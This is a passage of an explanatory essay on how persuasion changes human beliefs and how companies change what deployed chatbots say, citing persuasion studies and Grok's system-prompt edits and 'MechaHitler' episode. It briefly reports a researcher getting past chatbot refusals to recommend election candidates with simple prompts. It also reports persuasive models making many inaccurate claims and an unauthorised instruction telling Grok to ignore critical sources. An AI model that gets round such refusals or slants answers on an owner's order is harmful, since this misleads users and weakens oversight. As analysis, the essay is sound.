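| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Personal information made very little difference to how persuasive the models were, though many people worry that an AI will persuade them by learning their weaknesses. The models were most persuasive when they gave many facts, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. They were less persuasive when told to use deep canvassing than when simply told to be as persuasive as they could. So either the Miami conversations worked for reasons that don't carry over to a chatbot, or the method works better on prejudice than on policy views.

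The extra facts were often wrong. When researchers told the later version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model combining all the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at first by 26.5. In such conversations, the models made about 22 checkable claims, 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation contained between five and six claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

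People apparently responded to the amount of evidence the models offered, and the models became less accurate as they offered more. The false claims themselves don't seem to have helped persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

Chatbots may already be better than most people at changing minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion contest, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive, at least in writing. Campaign canvassers' results may therefore underestimate how far a good argument can move people.

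### How long changes last, and what they cost

The table puts the main results in the same unit. The points for votes and for ratings still measure different things.

| Attempt | What changed | Effect in points | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign contact within two months of a general election | Vote | 0.1 | Not applicable |
| Campaign contact on ballot measures | Vote | 3.2 | Not applicable |
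| Deep canvassing | Warmth towards transgender people | About 10 | Still clear after three months |
| Deep canvassing | Support for a law | 6 after six weeks | 5 after three months |
| Chatbot on a political issue | Agreement | 9.4 | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect left after one month |
| Chatbot on a conspiracy theory | Belief | About 16 for someone who starts at 80 | Still present after two months |

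More than half of the change in political opinion disappeared within a month, perhaps partly because people kept hearing the other side. Even so, the change lasted longer than the change a user makes by persuading a chatbot, which is normally lost when the conversation ends.

The sizes of the effects are harder to compare because the studies measured different things. Geng and colleagues counted how often GPT-5 changed its stated position, which was in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged movements along a scale, which gave 9.4 points. Someone who moves from 55 to 45 on such a scale changes sides, while someone who moves from 90 to 60 moves three times as far but doesn't.

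The cost of persuading one person depends on how many people a campaign has to contact for each one who changes:

cost per person persuaded = cost per contact ÷ share of people persuaded

A campaign can spend little per contact and still spend a great deal per extra vote. Suppose, for illustration, that each contact costs $5. If one voter in 800 changes her vote, each extra vote costs $4,000. If one in 175 does, it costs $875. For a ballot measure, with an effect of 3.2 percentage points, it costs about $155.

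This formula doesn't work for ratings, because an average shift of 9.4 points doesn't show how many people changed their minds. But we can estimate the cost per point. A chatbot's side of the conversation costs very little, so most of the expense is the participant's time. Rani and colleagues paid people $8 for a 40-minute session, and at that rate nine minutes costs $1.80. Each point of agreement would then cost about 19 cents, or nearly 50 cents if we count only the part of the shift that lasts a month.

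Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 on documents to implant one claim in a model. The same amount would pay for 44 of these conversations, each of which would partly change one person's mind.

Even this estimate for people is optimistic, because it assumes they will agree to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and they note that few people may choose to spend nine minutes discussing politics with a machine. For their first set of conversations, they also picked issues on which opinion was fairly balanced, so people could move in either direction.

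### Corrections in everyday use

Most chatbot users haven't come to argue about a belief. A student might ask for reading on a topic and mention something false, and the model then has to correct her while answering a different question.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested such answers on 300 speakers of English, German and Chinese. Participants rated the accuracy of a false statement from 1 to 5, read a model's answer to a student who had mentioned it, chose search terms from the answer, and rated the statement again. Some answers said plainly that the statement was wrong. Others only hinted at this, sometimes after praising or confirming the statement, and others endorsed it outright.

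Among English and German speakers, only the plain refutation reliably moved ratings in the right direction. Even then, only 46.7% of the English speakers' ratings and 43.8% of the German speakers' marked the false statement as inaccurate. With hints alone, about 29% did in both languages. Among Chinese speakers, only answers that began with praise or agreement and then hinted at the error significantly changed ratings.

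These results may be poor because many readers missed the correction or didn't understand it. Stubbornness is probably not the main reason, since the statements came from technical exam questions and few people would have had a stake in them. The answers averaged 47 lines, only two or three of which questioned the statement, whereas the conversations about conspiracy theories were entirely about the belief.

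A successful correction may also leave people no better at spotting the next falsehood. In three sessions over four weeks, Rani and colleagues had 67 people judge whether news pictures with headlines were real or AI-generated. GPT-4o, with access to web search, then discussed each item with them and argued for the right answer. These conversations raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points. People who started with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who started with the right one kept it in almost 99%.

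After these conversations, people judged new items without help. Their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more of the fakes. The chatbot may not have caused this decline, since everyone in the study used it and tiredness or boredom could explain some of the drop. Accuracy at the start of each session, before that session's conversations, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance. The conversations corrected people's beliefs about particular news items, but after a month of practice people showed no sign of judging new ones better.

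## What happens when companies try to change deployed chatbots

Many experiments on editing and retraining used small models and facts the researchers had picked. Companies that run chatbots have larger models, full access to the weights and strong reasons to change what their products say. Outsiders rarely learn everything a company changed, so these cases are poor experiments, but they show how companies try to change a chatbot's answers when they badly want to.

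### Rewriting Grok's instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, makes the chatbot Grok, which also replies to posts on his social network X. Musk has often complained that Grok's answers are too "woke". The fastest way to change them is to edit the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company puts at the start of every conversation. An edit reaches all users at once, but it leaves the network's weights unchanged.

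In February 2025, an xAI employee told Grok to ignore sources that described Elon Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. xAI later said the change was unauthorised, according to the technology site The Decoder. Other changes followed Musk's complaints. WBUR (2025) describes a user who asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilisation and got the answer "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to "low fertility rates", one of his concerns.

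In early July 2025, xAI's published instructions told Grok to assume that subjective views in the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could support well. Fortune (2025) reports that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". Late on 7 July, a code update accidentally added some old instructions to the version of Grok on X. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

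xAI tested which instructions produced the behaviour and blamed three lines: that Grok was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", that it should match the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together they led Grok to repeat the hatred it found in a thread. The independent researcher Simon Willison initially suspected the published lines about bias and political correctness, but he notes that the line about not being afraid to offend was missing from xAI's published prompts. Outsiders therefore could not have found the cause. xAI could inspect every weight but still had to find it by trial and error, as Byrnes's point about access would suggest.

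xAI wrote in its apology, quoted by Wccftech, that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". This explanation is only partly convincing. The programmer Ian Bicking, cited by Willison, argued that a small change of prompt can't push other models into such behaviour. An instruction works through the model's weights, so its effect depends on how the company trained the model.

### How far the answers moved

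The New York Times measured these changes in September 2025, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* explains. The newspaper's reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API, the interface for software developers. They included the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. In May, Grok would not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the instructions of 6 July, it answered that data linked the left to more violent incidents.

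By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the answers also swung left just after the Hitler scandal, when xAI made a first repair, and swung back within days.

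xAI could therefore change Grok's answers easily, but it had much less control over which answers changed and in which direction. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati said "it's not that easy to control", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025). Quintin Pope had said that AI is a lot easier to control than people are. They could both be right, since a chatbot can be hard to control and still be easier to control than a person.

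### What stayed in the weights

Instructions seem to account for most of the shift. xAI also offered businesses a version of Grok without these instructions, and it gave the Times much more neutral answers, like those of ChatGPT and Gemini. *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, by Promptfoo, a company that sells testing tools, found Grok 4 to the right of most rivals but still left of centre, and harsher on Musk's companies than any other model tested. Where the centre lies is debatable, but both results suggest that training had left Grok closer to its rivals than its owner wanted.

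Musk also planned to change the weights. In June 2025, he announced that Grok would rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and removing errors, and that xAI would then retrain it on the result. He asked X users for "divisive facts" to train it on (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). He complained in a post quoted by Maginative that the internet contains far more left-wing than right-wing text. If that imbalance is the cause, new pretraining would be the thorough solution, but it is much slower than editing a prompt. SpaceX said in a May 2026 filing, quoted by Willison, that the next model, Grok 5, was still in training.

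A more recent test separates the weights from what a model finds online. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo, led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races in the American midterm elections. It asked about each race three times through the API and told the models to name one candidate. The table combines figures from 林's *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026) and Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026). The percentages leave out refusals and minor candidates.

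| Test | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| With web search, 479 races | 97.4% Democrats | 91.7% Republicans |
| Without search, 30 races | 24 Democrats, 1 Republican, 5 refusals | 3 Democrats, 27 refusals |
| Without search but with the candidates listed, races in which the model refused all three times | 43 of 479 | 441 of 479 |

With search on, Grok often drew on conservative sources. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of its answers, and the site of the campaign group Turning Point Action in 23%. Parikh concluded that GPT's choice is already largely in its weights, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds. This fits the figures, but training could be what leads Grok to those searches. Convovo also found that a request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove. These may have been hidden instructions,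 in which case even the test without search did not isolate the effect of the weights.

*Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the test doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to recommend a candidate, but Parikh got past the refusals with simple prompts and received recommendations much like those from the API. A company can thus stop a chatbot from expressing a leaning without removing it. However, choosing a candidate differs from believing a fact, and OpenAI may never have tried to remove this leaning.

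Training can also give a model habits that nobody planned. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, it sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed this with a question about colonising Mars. The published instructions didn't tell Grok to look up his posts. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI but, as xAI's model, should find out what the company or Musk had said. xAI responded by adding another line to the system prompt, telling Grok to rely on its "independent analysis".

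### Chatbots that deny the news

Outdated beliefs are a simpler case, because everyone agrees on the right answer and the chatbot's owner has no reason to keep the wrong one.

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. The model's pretraining data ended in 2024, and it had no internet access at first. It denied that the year was 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, it dismissed his attempts to prove the date and suggested that he was trying to mislead it. Once it could search, it accepted the date and apologised.

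Other users saw the same problem. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer describes asking Gemini 3 to edit nonfiction about recent events. In its summarised reasoning, the model treated the text as "a purely fictional scenario" because the date was 2025. A user on Google's developer forum had reported the same mistake in the previous generation. According to his post, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model blamed a 2025 date on a fault in his computer's clock. When he challenged it, it apologised for its "complete error" and then said that April 2025 was about a year away.

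Gemini was right not to accept the date on a stranger's word alone, but it started from a bad assumption. People can only use a model after its training has ended, so the model should expect the date to be later than anything in its training text. Gemini was also harder to persuade than the models that Sokol and colleagues argued out of 2 + 2 = 4.

Some chatbots also denied that American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. On 3 January 2026, hours after the capture, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", and Perplexity suggested that the user had probably seen misinformation. Claude and Gemini got it right, according to Gary Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, 16 months before the capture.

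The cutoff can't be the whole explanation. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the answer probably changed because the system searched.

Search works in three steps:

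1. An automatic routing system, which may include the model itself, judges whether the question needs fresh information.
2. If so, a search program finds relevant pages and puts text from them into the context window.
3. The model answers with the help of that text, and its weights stay the same.

Companies don't run a search for every question because it costs money and slows the answer down. According to CJR, the model may wrongly infer that its training data is enough. It then skips the search and returns to the old belief. A confident but outdated belief can therefore prevent the search that would correct it. In April 2026, three months after Maduro's capture, one user published a long conversation in which ChatGPT still disputed that it had happened (*Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, In That Howling Infinite, 2026).

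Search can also bring in new errors. After the Hitler scandal, people who asked Grok 4 for its surname sometimes got the answer "MechaHitler". It had no surname, so it searched the internet and found jokes about its earlier behaviour. xAI then instructed it not to rely on outside sources about its identity.

None of this shows how often chatbots deny recent events, because people publish the most striking answers and ignore the rest. Companies also have no duty to report corrections that failed before release. Even when answers clearly change, it can be hard to tell why. Kulp (2025) describes an MIT project that asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost daily in 2024. The traits that models associated with each candidate shifted over time, which could reflect the news, new instructions or unannounced updates.

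### How developers keep models current

Companies present search as the way to keep answers up to date. In passages quoted by CJR, OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask", and Anthropic's documentation says that search gives Claude access to content "beyond its knowledge cutoff". A model's stored beliefs change mainly when the company pretrains a new model, and even a new model can be well out of date. Gemini 3's training data ended in 2024, at least ten months before its release.

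Further training after pretraining could add recent facts, but Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly this way and start making up more answers. Developers can instead use further training to teach a model to look things up. In its announcement of Grok 4 Fast, which Willison quotes, xAI said it had trained the model with "tool-use reinforcement learning", which rewards a model for using tools such as search effectively.

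In the cases above, the known remedies were instructions, code repairs, and search, and none involved knowledge editing. Developers publish little about their training, so some may edit facts without announcing it. But knowledge editing is poorly suited to keeping a chatbot up to date, because each change in the world would need its own edit and checks. A search engine can find the news without those edits and give the model a full report to reason from.

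One public demonstration did alter a chatbot's internals. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recalls how Anthropic found the parts of Claude's network that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified them. When asked for a love story, the model wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge. Changing the network took much more work than editing a prompt, and it made the model mention the bridge where nobody wanted it.

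### Changing a product overnight

xAI's quick change to Grok supports the view that networks are easier to change than people. On 8 July 2025, Grok said that there were "potentially infinite" genders. By 11 July, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two. Everyone who used Grok on X got the new answers. No election campaign has changed what a whole country says in three days, and the general-election campaigns that Kalla and Broockman studied persuaded hardly anyone.

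The change was also cheap. At the $3 per million tokens that xAI charged developers for Grok 4 in 2025, a 1,240-token prompt adds about 0.4 cents to each request, or $3,720 per million requests. xAI's own costs are presumably lower. Unlike a change to the weights, though, the prompt adds this cost to every request.

A system prompt is closer to a script than to a political campaign, which tries to change what voters think. A company can change what its call-centre staff say overnight by giving them a new script, without changing their beliefs. Grok is still easier to redirect than the staff, because it needs no training session and can't resign. Without the script, both are likely to go back to what they said before.
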